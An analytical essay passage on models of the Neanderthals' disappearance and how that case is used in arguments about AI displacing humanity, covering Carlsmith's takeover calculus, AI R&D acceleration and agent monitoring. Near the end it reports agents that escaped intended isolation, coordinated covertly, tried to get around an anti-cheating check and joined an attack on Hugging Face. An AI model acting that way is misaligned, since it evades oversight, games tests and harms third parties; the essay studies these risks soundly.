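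Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that the two populations exploited similar niches, which supports the assumption that they relied on the same food. But the regions best suited to each species hardly overlap on the more recent habitat maps by Burke and colleagues. If those maps are right, most Neanderthals had few competitors nearby, and the calculation applies only to the areas where the two populations met.

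Evidence from different regions also conflicts with the simplest version of the model. Because the food supply cancels out of the ratio, Neanderthals should have lasted no longer on rich land than on poor land. But Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, found that where plant growth was low or unstable, Neanderthals disappeared before Homo sapiens arrived or just afterwards. Where it was high and stable, the two populations coexisted for longer, and the length of the overlap correlated with how many small and medium-sized herbivores the land could support. Perhaps Homo sapiens had a larger advantage when food was scarce, or perhaps poor land supported so few Neanderthals that chance events could wipe them out.

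### Culture that raises the carrying capacity

An advantage can also change as a population grows. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds each species' level of culture to the standard ecological model of two competing species. Better techniques raise the land's carrying capacity by letting people get more food from it. A larger population can in turn maintain more techniques, as in Henrich's model.

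Suppose a region can support 1,000 Neanderthals, or 1,250 Homo sapiens with better techniques, and it is full of Neanderthals when 50 Homo sapiens arrive. The total of 1,050 people is more than Neanderthals can sustain with their techniques, so their numbers fall, but fewer than Homo sapiens can sustain, so their numbers rise. If the two populations compete fully for food, this continues until the Neanderthals are gone, even though they outnumbered the newcomers 20 to one at the start.

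If such a small group of Homo sapiens lost enough of its techniques, as Henrich's model predicts, the land could support no more Homo sapiens than Neanderthals, and their advantage would disappear. A small group can displace a larger one only if its cultural advantage is big enough, according to Popular Archaeology's summary of the result.

According to *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026), feedback between population size and culture can also keep a population either small with little culture or large with a lot, even when abilities are the same. Homo sapiens might have reached the larger state first because it had more land or a better climate. It would then have had a large advantage over the Neanderthals even if a child of either species could have learned the other's techniques.

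Gilpin and his colleagues tested whether a difference in culture could explain the replacement. They did not test whether that difference existed, and they acknowledge that a sizable minority of archaeologists dispute that Homo sapiens had a higher level of culture.

### Climate, interbreeding and competition in one simulation

The models above leave out geography, and most also leave out the changing climate. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated both populations moving across a map as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. In his model, they compete for the same food and a small fraction interbreed. He could switch climate swings, interbreeding and competition on or off separately, as he explained in Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*.

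The climate swings he tested, called Dansgaard–Oeschger events, began with rapid warming followed by slower cooling. They had important effects in some regions, especially northern Europe, but were not a major cause of the extinction as a whole. Interbreeding also played only a minor part. According to the abstract of his preprint, quoted by Dispatches from Turtle Island (2020), the extinction looked realistic only when Homo sapiens was "considerably more effective in exploiting scarce glacial food resources".

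Timmermann didn't identify the source of this advantage. Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020) lists his suggestions as better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems and higher birth rates. Of these, only better hunting involves thinking, and people can learn to hunt better.

Timmermann's simulations show that a large advantage in getting food would explain the Neanderthals' extinction, but not that Homo sapiens had such an advantage. He had to choose how effective Homo sapiens was at getting food, and he judged the choice by whether the simulated Neanderthals disappeared as the real ones did. He therefore overstates the result when he says, in a press release from his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, that the simulations clearly show this was the first major extinction caused by our species.

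### Simulations with and without Homo sapiens

Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana B. Marín-Arroyo came to a different conclusion in November 2026, in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*. They first used reconstructions of the past climate to estimate how much plant matter each part of Europe produced, how many herbivores lived on it, and how strongly other predators competed for the meat. From these estimates, they calculated how each area's carrying capacity for people changed over time.

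The team then used an agent-based model, which simulates many separate units that each follow simple rules. The simulated populations grew, moved, met and sometimes died out. The team ran thousands of simulations with different diets, growth rates and mobility, and left Homo sapiens out of some of the runs.

Accounts of the study differ on the period it covers. The preprint gives 55,000 to 30,000 years ago. Discover, which quotes the published paper, gives 55,000 to 27,000, and Europa Press, which reports the university's press release, gives 50,000 to 35,000. All three ranges include the replacement, so the difference doesn't affect the main result.

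In simulations without Homo sapiens, Neanderthals retreated from east to west and from north to south as the climate changed. They vanished from whole regions but, according to Discover, died out completely in less than 2% of runs. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) instead reports that they survived in 98% of runs in which Homo sapiens populations stayed small. Discover is more likely to be right, because it quotes a passage from the paper about simulations that excluded Homo sapiens.

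The Neanderthals' risk of extinction rose sharply once Homo sapiens spread through Europe in large numbers. The food supply fell most steeply between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, according to the Spanish news agency EFE, and Neanderthals withdrew from the worst-affected areas. In the simulations, Homo sapiens often occupied this land before Neanderthals could return, leaving the remaining Neanderthal groups further apart with fewer chances to find mates.

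Neanderthal bands that lived close together or moved around a lot lasted longer than isolated ones. According to a Russian news report, *Вымирание неандертальцев* ("The extinction of the Neanderthals"), Neanderthals with low birth rates died out in 16% of simulation runs when mobility was high and in 98.2% when groups were isolated. The report also says that severe cold spells increased the pressure from competitors and raised the extinction risk even for larger populations, from 10.4% to 63.5%.

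The effect of distance is harder to interpret for Homo sapiens. Better-connected groups had more stable populations, but Infobae reports that populations were larger where bands were farther apart. The team suggests that spreading out helped the population grow, but population growth could also have caused the bands to spread out. In the simulations, the first Homo sapiens groups often retreated or died out, as the people of Ranis did, before later groups settled permanently.

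The well-connected Neanderthals that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied in Belgium and France are a partial check on these results, because they disappeared too. Their disappearance doesn't contradict the model, in which good connections reduce the risk without removing it, but it does mean that isolation can't be the main reason Neanderthals disappeared from that region.

### Higher density without a selective advantage

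The preprint's abstract states that the arrival of Homo sapiens made Neanderthal extinction more likely "without requiring a selective advantage". But EFE reports that the study estimated Homo sapiens could live at densities about 25% higher than Neanderthals, especially in central and eastern Europe. The Russian report puts the difference at 35%, gives a density of about 19.8 people per 100 square kilometres, and attributes the difference to diet and lower energy needs. If the reported density is correct, it is probably a theoretical maximum, because it is at least ten times what Burke took from records of recent hunter-gatherers.

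Whether a 25% higher density counts as an advantage depends on how much food each newcomer took. Suppose 60 Neanderthals and 50 Homo sapiens live in an area that can feed either 100 Neanderthals or 125 Homo sapiens.

If Homo sapiens reached higher densities only because each person ate four-fifths as much as a Neanderthal, the 50 newcomers eat as much as 40 Neanderthals would. The area is then exactly full for both populations, so neither can grow at the other's expense, and Homo sapiens has no selective advantage despite its higher density.

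But if each newcomer took as much food from the Neanderthals as another Neanderthal would, the land would in effect hold 110 Neanderthals when it can feed only 100. The Neanderthals would decline while Homo sapiens, still below 125, kept growing. The speed depends on how quickly a population grows when it has plenty of room. At 2% a year, the advantage would be 10 to 12% per generation, and Neanderthals would fall from 99% to 1% of the population in about 2,000 years. At 0.4% a year, the same fall would take about 10,000 years.

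The team's two statements can therefore both be true. A simpler way to reconcile them is that Homo sapiens may have made extinction more likely even in runs where the two species were equally good competitors. The higher density would then have raised the odds of extinction without being necessary for it. Either way, the study isn't evidence that Homo sapiens had no advantage. It does weaken the case for superior cognition, because a lighter body that needed less food could have produced the higher density.

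### Simulations of Iberia

The calculation of s assumes that the two populations competed, but in some places they may never have met. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) simulated both populations in Spain and Portugal between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago. The researchers scored how well each 20-kilometre square suited each population, based on the climate at 99 sites attributed to Neanderthals and 66 attributed to early Homo sapiens. They set the carrying capacity of a square by multiplying its score by a maximum density that they chose. In the simulation, a population shrank where people became too sparse to find mates.

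They ran the model for Neanderthals alone with three sets of inputs, 1,000 times each, varying all the inputs by 10% between runs.

| Setting | Maximum density (people per 100 km²) | Highest growth rate (per year) | Neanderthals in Iberia |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 5% | 2,000–3,000 |
| Middle | 2 | 2% | 500–1,500 |
| Low | 1 | 1% | About 100 |

Severe cold reduced the Neanderthal population in every setting but was not enough to wipe it out in the high and middle settings. In the low setting, Neanderthals died out in 10% of runs and fell below 50 people in 60%, mostly during a cold spell called Heinrich Event 5, before Homo sapiens arrived. The simulated Neanderthals that survived this cold spell also survived the next one.

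When Shao and colleagues added Homo sapiens to their simulations, the newcomers' population grew from about 400 to nearly 1,700 between 42,500 and 41,000 years ago, mostly in southwestern France and along Spain's northern coast. The two populations lived largely apart. In most simulations they did not meet, Shao told Archaeology. If that is what happened, Iberia's Neanderthals disappeared without direct competition, and no value of s can explain their disappearance.

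The study also allowed for interbreeding, with a 1% chance of it set as an input to the model. The resulting share of people with mixed ancestry averaged 2 to 6%, depending on the Neanderthal setting used. Schreiber (2025), in *Climate driven model explores Neanderthal and modern human overlap in Iberia*, incorrectly reports that 2 to 6% of the final population had mixed ancestry in about 1% of runs.

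The choice of Neanderthal setting is a bigger problem. The high setting matched the known sites best, but Shao and colleagues rejected it for the final period, reasoning that such a large, fast-growing population would have survived and so the true values must have been lower. This is a reasonable way to estimate the inputs, but the model can't also explain the extinction, because they used the extinction to choose those inputs.

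Shao and colleagues say they chose similar maximum densities for both populations because they did not assume that Neanderthals had less technological or cognitive ability. But in the main runs with both populations, the maximum was 3 people per 100 square kilometres for Homo sapiens and 2 for Neanderthals. This 50% difference is twice the one in the Cantabrian study.

### What models with adjustable inputs can establish

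All these models have inputs that nobody can measure directly, such as birth rates, mobility and how much food each population could get from the land. Modellers can usually find some combination of inputs that ends with the Neanderthals extinct, and Vaesen and colleagues did so without including any competitors in the model. A simulation that ends in extinction therefore shows that a cause could have been sufficient, which is useful when critics have called it impossible, but it doesn't show that the cause operated.

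A model's result is better evidence when it holds across many inputs and when separate models agree on it. Timmermann, the Cantabrian team, and Shao and colleagues used different models, and all found that climate change alone was unlikely to wipe out a reasonably healthy Neanderthal population. The three models could still share an error, because they all rely on uncertain climate reconstructions.

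Modelling teams have reached different conclusions about whether Homo sapiens needed an advantage, partly because they asked different questions. Timmermann tried to simulate an extinction that matched the real one, and had to give Homo sapiens a considerable advantage to do it. Vidal-Cordasco and his co-authors make a weaker claim in their abstract, that Homo sapiens increased the likelihood of extinction. Newcomers with no advantage could increase that likelihood just by occupying land, and still take far too long to replace the Neanderthals in most runs.

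Researchers can also test a model on evidence they did not use to build it. The Iberian simulations placed Neanderthals near Cardina-Salto do Boi, a Portuguese site that Shao and colleagues had left out when they scored the habitats. Excavators there report that Neanderthals persisted after 41,000 years ago. This match supports the habitat map, but it does not show that the model is right about why Neanderthals disappeared.

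Archaeologists have far too few skeletons to measure the advantage directly by comparing births and deaths in the two populations. Suppose 50% of Homo sapiens children reached adulthood and 47.5% of Neanderthal children did, a relative disadvantage of 5%. Even if the skeletons were representative of both populations, archaeologists would need about 6,000 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

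## How the comparison is used in arguments about AI

Some writers on the dangers of AI cite the Neanderthals as a precedent for what could happen to us. They seldom say which explanation of the replacement they accept, though their arguments often depend on it. Many of these arguments draw on a more general one about intelligence and power.

### The second species argument

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls this the "second species" argument. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks. Ngo argues that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of the following:

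1. People build AIs that are much more intelligent than they are.
2. Those AIs act on their own in pursuit of large-scale goals.
3. The goals are misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people don't want.
4. The AIs gain control of humanity's future.

The fourth step relies on a premise about the past. Ngo holds that people control the world more than any other species does because intelligence allowed them to coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* attributes human dominance primarily to superior cognitive abilities. Smith (2026), in *you are no longer the smartest type*, warns that people are ceasing to be the most intelligent beings on the planet and compares this to sleeping next to a tiger, which is an odd comparison because tigers are dangerous without being more intelligent than people.

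Ngo himself qualifies the premise. He very much doubts that one modern person, sent back to the Stone Age with today's knowledge, could take over the world. That person could be in only one place at a time, would have little infrastructure and might die in an accident. An AGI could run as thousands of copies, at which point Ngo thinks the word "species" becomes more appropriate. He also credits human success to a relentless drive to survive, which an AI might not have. He is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third and the second, in each case assuming that the earlier premises are true.

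He describes two ways people could lose control. In one, AGIs gradually come to run companies and institutions because people are less competitive at important tasks. In the other, a single AGI makes a technological breakthrough powerful enough to let it seize control. The gradual version is much closer to the ecological models of the Neanderthals' disappearance, in which many separate bands compete and nobody directs the outcome.

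AI Impacts also lists objections to the premise. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them. A calculator is better than anyone at sums, so people making the argument have to specify which abilities matter. And human dominance may come from storing and sharing information through culture, rather than from individual minds. This last objection applies Henrich's explanation of unequal technology to our whole species.

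### Chimpanzees and Neanderthals

Most people who make the argument compare humans to apes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could stay in control of more intelligent machines. Others use chimpanzees as the example. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals had "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them.

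This answer is reasonable for chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, but poor for Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours and who probably planned well enough to make tar under a cover. In La Nación's *¿Qué les pasó a los neandertales?*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks says that early researchers thought Neanderthals were halfway between chimpanzees and us, and that specialists now put them 95% of the way to us. If Homo sapiens replaced them by arriving in greater numbers, it didn't need to be more intelligent to do so.

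The outcomes also differ. Neanderthals died out, while chimpanzees still exist, though people largely decide how much forest they have left. The competition models would predict this difference, because Neanderthals and Homo sapiens hunted many of the same animals, while chimpanzees live mostly on food that people don't need. The chimpanzee comparison therefore supports a conclusion about losing control to something far more intelligent, while the Neanderthal comparison supports one about dying out in competition with something that need not be much more intelligent.

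Some people find hope in a comparison with apes. *Are We Their Chimps?* predicts that a sufficiently capable AI would identify with people as its precursors, much as people identify somewhat with chimpanzees. The Neanderthals are a discouraging precedent. Homo sapiens had children with them, which suggests at least some fellow feeling, but the Neanderthals still disappeared.

### Vinding on steps that cannot be repeated

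Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the comparison is misleading even when it is made with chimpanzees. He says two things separate humans from chimpanzees: symbolic language, and technology that each generation improves. He calls these zero-to-one differences because a species goes from having none to having some only once. A more intelligent AI could improve on human science, but it could not repeat the step from no science to science.

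Vinding adds that most of this step happened long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early people presumably could have learned physics if someone had taught them. The gap in power between people and chimpanzees therefore grew largely through culture, and we can learn little from it about what a better brain could do alone. He concludes that we should not expect one machine to pull suddenly ahead of everyone else just because its "brain" has improved.

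Vinding also doubts that the best humans are far from the limits of ability, at least in chess. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner scores about 300, the best human ever reached 2,882, and a perfect player might reach about 3,600. The gap between a beginner and the best human is thus more than three times the gap between the best human and a perfect player. But by Vinding's figures, a player 700 points behind wins only about 1.5% of the time, so when two sides compete directly, the smaller gap can be enough for one of them to lose nearly every game.

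Vinding's historical point is a good one, but it doesn't rebut the Neanderthal version of the argument. Neanderthals already had technology that probably built on earlier techniques, and most specialists grant them some form of language. Homo sapiens replaced them even though archaeologists can't identify any ability that Neanderthals lacked entirely. In the simplest competition model, a 5% advantage in surviving children would have been enough. Vinding says explicitly that his essay is not a case for complacency. His objection counts against a sudden takeover by one AI system, but much less against a slow displacement by many.

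### Trade or violence

In July 2024, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, argued over whether we can learn anything about AI from the Neanderthals' fate. They were commenting on a post called *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024), in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when it would be rational for an AI to try to take over the world.

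Carlsmith's answer is that the AI has to prefer its best takeover plan to the "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without taking over. Let B be the value that the AI places on this alternative, T the value of a successful takeover (less anything it would dislike doing along the way), F the value of a failed attempt, and p the chance of success. Then a takeover is worth attempting if pT + (1 − p)F is greater than B, or

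p > (B − F) / (T − F)

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth nothing. The AI should attempt it only if its chance of success is above 90% when the alternative is worth 90, or above 20% when the alternative is worth 20. Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments for AI risk assume that takeover would be very easy. An AI that is almost certain to succeed needs only a slight preference for taking over. Bostrom once imagined an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has really produced a single paperclip, and Carlsmith thinks the silliness of this example shows that Bostrom assumed the AI would have little to lose by trying. If takeover is hard, the AI's choice is much less clear.

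Matthew Barnett argued in a comment on the post that AIs would usually do better by trade and compromise than by war. An AI could seek the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy what it wanted. War destroys resources and may end in defeat, and other AIs would also resist anyone who tried to take over. Barnett expects any such war to be between mixed coalitions of people and AIs. He also thinks the argument that powerful agents with different values will try to seize power from you proves too much, because almost nobody fully shares his values and the rest of humanity has not violently disempowered him.

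Erich Grunewald replied that the same considerations had all applied to Homo sapiens and Neanderthals. Violence was risky, Neanderthals had strong reasons to fight back, and peaceful trade would have been safer. No one was in charge of Homo sapiens, and their groups probably often fought each other. The Neanderthals still went extinct, in his view largely because of Homo sapiens. He suggested that AIs might similarly compete with people for land and energy, and might outnumber them and multiply faster. He called the analogy imperfect and only one of several reasons for concern.

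Barnett answered by separating two claims. The weaker is that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. The stronger is that this happens *by default*, because the more intelligent population develops goals that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share values. He accepted the weaker claim, citing the Neanderthals as evidence, and said he had meant to argue only against the stronger one.

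He was right that one extinction can't establish what happens by default. But he also remarked that the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak. If so, their extinction supports the claim that a population can disappear beside another whose members are about as intelligent. It doesn't support even his weaker claim, which is about a less intelligent population.

Grunewald's best point is that a takeover can happen without anyone choosing it. Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over only if it picks a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to a takeover. By that standard, Homo sapiens probably never tried to take over Europe. No band could have known how many Neanderthals were left or planned for an outcome 2,000 years away. Neanderthals could still have lost all their land even if each band only hunted, moved and raised children. Even if Barnett's comparison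 of the costs of war and trade is correct, the weaker side may not be safe, because peaceful competition can also end in extinction.

Grunewald went too far in saying that all of Barnett's arguments apply to the Neanderthals. Barnett's AIs would operate under laws that protect property and punish theft. As far as anyone knows, Neanderthals and Homo sapiens shared no courts or contracts. Their history therefore can't show whether laws would protect one group from another, though it may show that the prospect of losses from fighting isn't enough protection.

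Grunewald's argument requires Homo sapiens to have been a main cause of the extinction, whether through better techniques, larger groups or steady immigration. It doesn't require superior cognition. The argument would fail if the Neanderthals had been about to die out anyway, as in the simulations by Vaesen and colleagues. The model by Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues favours Grunewald on this point, because its simulated Neanderthals seldom died out completely without Homo sapiens.

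The commenters also disagreed about whether a peaceful takeover would be bad. Barnett imagined robots that think and feel exactly as people do and lawfully come to own most of the world's wealth. He saw no reason to object to them more than to rich people. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that AIs in control might decide, by legitimate means, that people use too many resources, reduce their rights and keep only a small population in something like a nature reserve. He added that people have a responsibility for what they create. A peaceful loss of resources still leaves a group without them, so the Neanderthal case is a reason to take Cotton-Barratt's worry seriously, though it can't settle the moral question.

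### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) makes a more general case that AIs could displace humans without planning to. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, including AIs, and that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may therefore be better at persisting, and if they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

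*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, even if the AI has no selfish motive. Its examples include an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. The people may be delighted with the result, but they have less control.

This reasoning resembles the calculation of s, which depends only on the difference in growth rates. The Neanderthal case would therefore fit Hendrycks's argument equally well if Homo sapiens won through better weapons, bodies that needed less energy, or resistance to disease. It wouldn't fit if Kolodny and Feldman are right, because in their model Homo sapiens replaces the Neanderthals through migration and chance, without selection between the two species.

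Even if selection drove the replacement, that would not show that selfishness was the cause. Nobody has evidence that Homo sapiens treated other species worse than Neanderthals did. Selection can also favour usefulness to another species, as it has with dogs, which vastly outnumber wolves because people feed and breed them. People now choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose dogs, so selection could favour systems that serve people well. This depends on people keeping control of the choice, which the *Overview* warns may be difficult in an ecosystem of competing AIs. The argument also does not establish that the AIs that spread would displace people, since that depends on whether AIs and people need the same things.

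### Recent uses of the Neanderthals

In 2026, several writers made the comparison from the Neanderthals' point of view. Pinheiro (2026), in *We Are the Neanderthals*, describes the Neanderthals as strong, skilled and socially organised people who cared for their injured, and expects human intelligence to undergo a similar "quiet replacement". glia.ca's *The Inheritors* discusses AGI through William Golding's 1955 novel of the same name, which describes the arrival of Homo sapiens as Neanderthals experience it. The glia.ca piece attributes the real extinction to slaughter, competition, disease and assimilation together.

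*Somos los neandertales* (2026), a column in the Chilean newspaper El Mostrador, says that a Neanderthal could not have guessed the newcomers' intentions because it lacked "the world from which to understand them", not because it lacked intelligence. The column warns that an AI wouldn't need to force people to obey, because it could argue better than they could. It adds that Neanderthals at least had time, since their displacement took thousands of years, while ours might take three or four years, or perhaps a decade.

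Barnett suggested that merging with AIs may be humanity's best hope of surviving in the long run, as merging with Homo sapiens perhaps was for the Neanderthals. In 2017, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also called a merger probably the best case. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, but he didn't mention Neanderthals.

| Use | Explanation it assumes | If another explanation is true |
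|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: people outplan their rivals | Superior cognition | Fails for Neanderthals, though it may hold for chimpanzees |
| Grunewald: trade did not save them | Competition and larger numbers | Holds unless Neanderthals would have died out anyway |
| Pinheiro: a capable people gave way | A meeting of two intelligences | The warning holds, but the danger need not come from intelligence |
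| El Mostrador: they lacked the newcomers' world | Accumulated culture | The point about understanding weakens if numbers or chance decided the outcome |
| glia.ca: several causes together | No single one | Holds in most cases, but gives little guidance on what to prevent |
| Barnett: merging as survival | Absorption by interbreeding | Fails where Neanderthals died out without mixing |

The column's point about time is weaker than it looks, because slow change helps only those who can see it and respond. Neanderthals would not have noticed a 5% difference in surviving children, whereas people today can at least follow AI's progress from month to month. The column itself calls for responses such as pauses, limits and audits.

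The genetic evidence also makes merging with AI look less attractive. Some Neanderthal DNA survives, but no Neanderthal community does, and the late groups in Belgium and France seem to have left little or no DNA. An argument for merging that uses the Neanderthals as a model should define what counts as survival.

### What one case can support

A single case most easily establishes that something is possible. The Neanderthal case shows that a widespread and capable human population can disappear after another arrives. Because the cause is still disputed, it doesn't yet show that this can happen without a difference in intelligence. The farmers who displaced many of Europe's hunter-gatherers are a better example of displacement without such a difference, since archaeologists don't attribute their success to greater intelligence.

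A single case is much weaker evidence about probability. Suppose we know nothing about how often an incoming population replaces the one already there, and treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one replacement, our best estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but there is a 95% probability that the true rate is between 16% and 99%. If we add the Levant, where Homo sapiens gave way to Neanderthals, as a case in which the newcomers failed, the estimate falls back to 50%. If we also add the people of Ranis, it falls to 40%. The result depends mostly on what we count as a case. People looking for a precedent for extinction also naturally pick a population that went extinct, which biases the choice.

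Inferring a mechanism is harder still. The replacement is evidence for superior cognition only to the extent that superior cognition made it more likely than the alternatives did. Suppose the chance of replacement was 90% if Homo sapiens had superior cognition and 50% if it had no advantage. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give superior cognition a probability of 64%. But if a larger population would also have made replacement 90% likely, the outcome can't help us choose between population size and cognition. We would need evidence from skulls, genomes and campsites for that, and the evidence so far hasn't settled the question.

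People may choose the explanation of the extinction that matches their fears. *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'* (Sahlins and Osborne, 2026) describes how theories of the extinction have often reflected the worries of the society that produced them. In *Ludovic Slimak, paleoantropólogo francés*, Slimak told La Tercera that talking about Neanderthals is an excuse to talk about ourselves. He thinks researchers have looked for a catastrophe like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but that the greater efficiency of Homo sapiens ended the Neanderthals. His explanation also matches a current worry, about machines that work more efficiently than people.

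## Which explanations apply to people and AI systems

AI systems could displace people without killing anyone, by taking over the work, decisions and resources that people now control. How that might happen and what could prevent it depend on which of the four explanations of the Neanderthals' disappearance also applies to people and AI systems.

### Strong but uneven abilities

If superior cognition decides the outcome, as the second species argument assumes, people can expect to stay in control until AI systems think better than people do. AI systems are improving quickly on many tests. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many of these into one index, and the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

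*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figure was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

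A model that fails half the time is still a poor replacement for a reliable worker. Anthropic's Economic Index report also finds that Claude succeeds less often as tasks get longer. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's interface for developers. This measures use rather than ability, but it suggests that any competition with people is now much stronger in some occupations than in others.

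AI developers are also using AI to improve AI. Anthropic rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

METR spent eleven weeks examining how the use of AI affected Anthropic's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It warns that its measure may exaggerate the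 real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders also cannot verify much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The evidence that Homo sapiens replaced the Neanderthals through superior cognition is weak, but that is no reason to worry less about AI. Any inherited difference between the two species could change only as fast as genes spread, while developers can release a more capable model within months.

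### Exact copies and short memories

A human population can lose a skill if too few people practise it. AI systems don't have this problem, because training stores what a model has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A computer can copy these numbers exactly, so one stored file preserves a skill as well as a million running copies would. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with human expertise, which takes years to acquire and which nobody can copy directly.

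Improvements also spread faster among AI systems. Once a developer trains a model to do something new, every copy made from the new weights can do it. A hunter who improved a spear had to teach each apprentice separately, and an apprentice in another valley might never hear of it.

However, identical copies also make the same mistakes. In Henrich's model, skills improve only because learners vary. Copies of one AI model vary less, although chance and different instructions still lead them to try different things. To improve every copy, a developer has to find out which attempts worked and train the AI model on those attempts.

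Current AI systems retain little from one task to the next by themselves, because a model's weights don't change in ordinary use. An agent can use what it has read or tried during a task, but it loses this when the task ends unless it has saved notes for a later agent or the developer includes the record in later training. A thousand copies could therefore each discover the same technique on Monday and have to discover it again on Tuesday. A hunter-gatherer child is a better learner in this respect, because the child remembers what they learned the day before.

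People can also benefit from what AI systems learn, just as Neanderthals could in principle have copied Homo sapiens. In a study of its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that agents were not substituting for expertise. People who understood the work better got more good work out of the agent. This is evidence, at least for now, against the view that AI systems simply compete with people. But the study covered only people who use the agent, so it can't measure how many others employers no longer hire.

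People and firms might also stop paying to develop skills that they expect machines to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. With fewer learners, the best human experts would become less skilled, as in Henrich's model.

### Thousands of agents

If Homo sapiens replaced the Neanderthals because their groups were larger and better connected, AI systems would not need to be individually more intelligent than people to displace them, but they would need to be numerous and work together well. They are already numerous. According to Raj, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

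Thirty thousand agents that work separately are more like scattered bands than a large society. The best evidence on how well agents can cooperate comes from an unplanned incident in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

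The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. The agents also developed signals for stopping or vetoing an action and for marking who was responsible for a task. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

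Their cooperation was also badly misdirected. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, so they looked for ways to cheat. In the days before the attack, they spent most of their joint effort on getting around a check against cheating that they believed was part of the test. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put that check in place. Better connections spread false beliefs as easily as useful techniques. METR's figures are estimates because it had to use AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read much of the material.

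Even so, the speed is remarkable by human standards. More than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours of the first message. A group of 1,200 has about 719,000 possible pairs, and any pair can exchange information through a board that everyone can read, without travelling or already knowing of each other. People can do this on the internet, but they read and write much more slowly.

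A large group of agents is more fragile than its size suggests. Agents that run on one company's computers face many of the same setbacks at the same time, as neighbouring bands do in a cold winter. A power cut, a software fault or a decision by the company can stop them all. In the July incident, activity on the board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended. People are spread over thousands of cities and institutions, which gives them an advantage that Homo sapiens may have had over the Neanderthals.

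Companies can also watch agents more closely than any human society watches its members. Every action of the agents in Anthropic's count passes through an automatic monitor before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000, according to Raj. The system flags about 100,000 records a week for review, but people see only about 50 of the most serious. The value of the monitoring therefore depends mostly on whether the automatic checks pick out the right cases.

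### Computing power as carrying capacity

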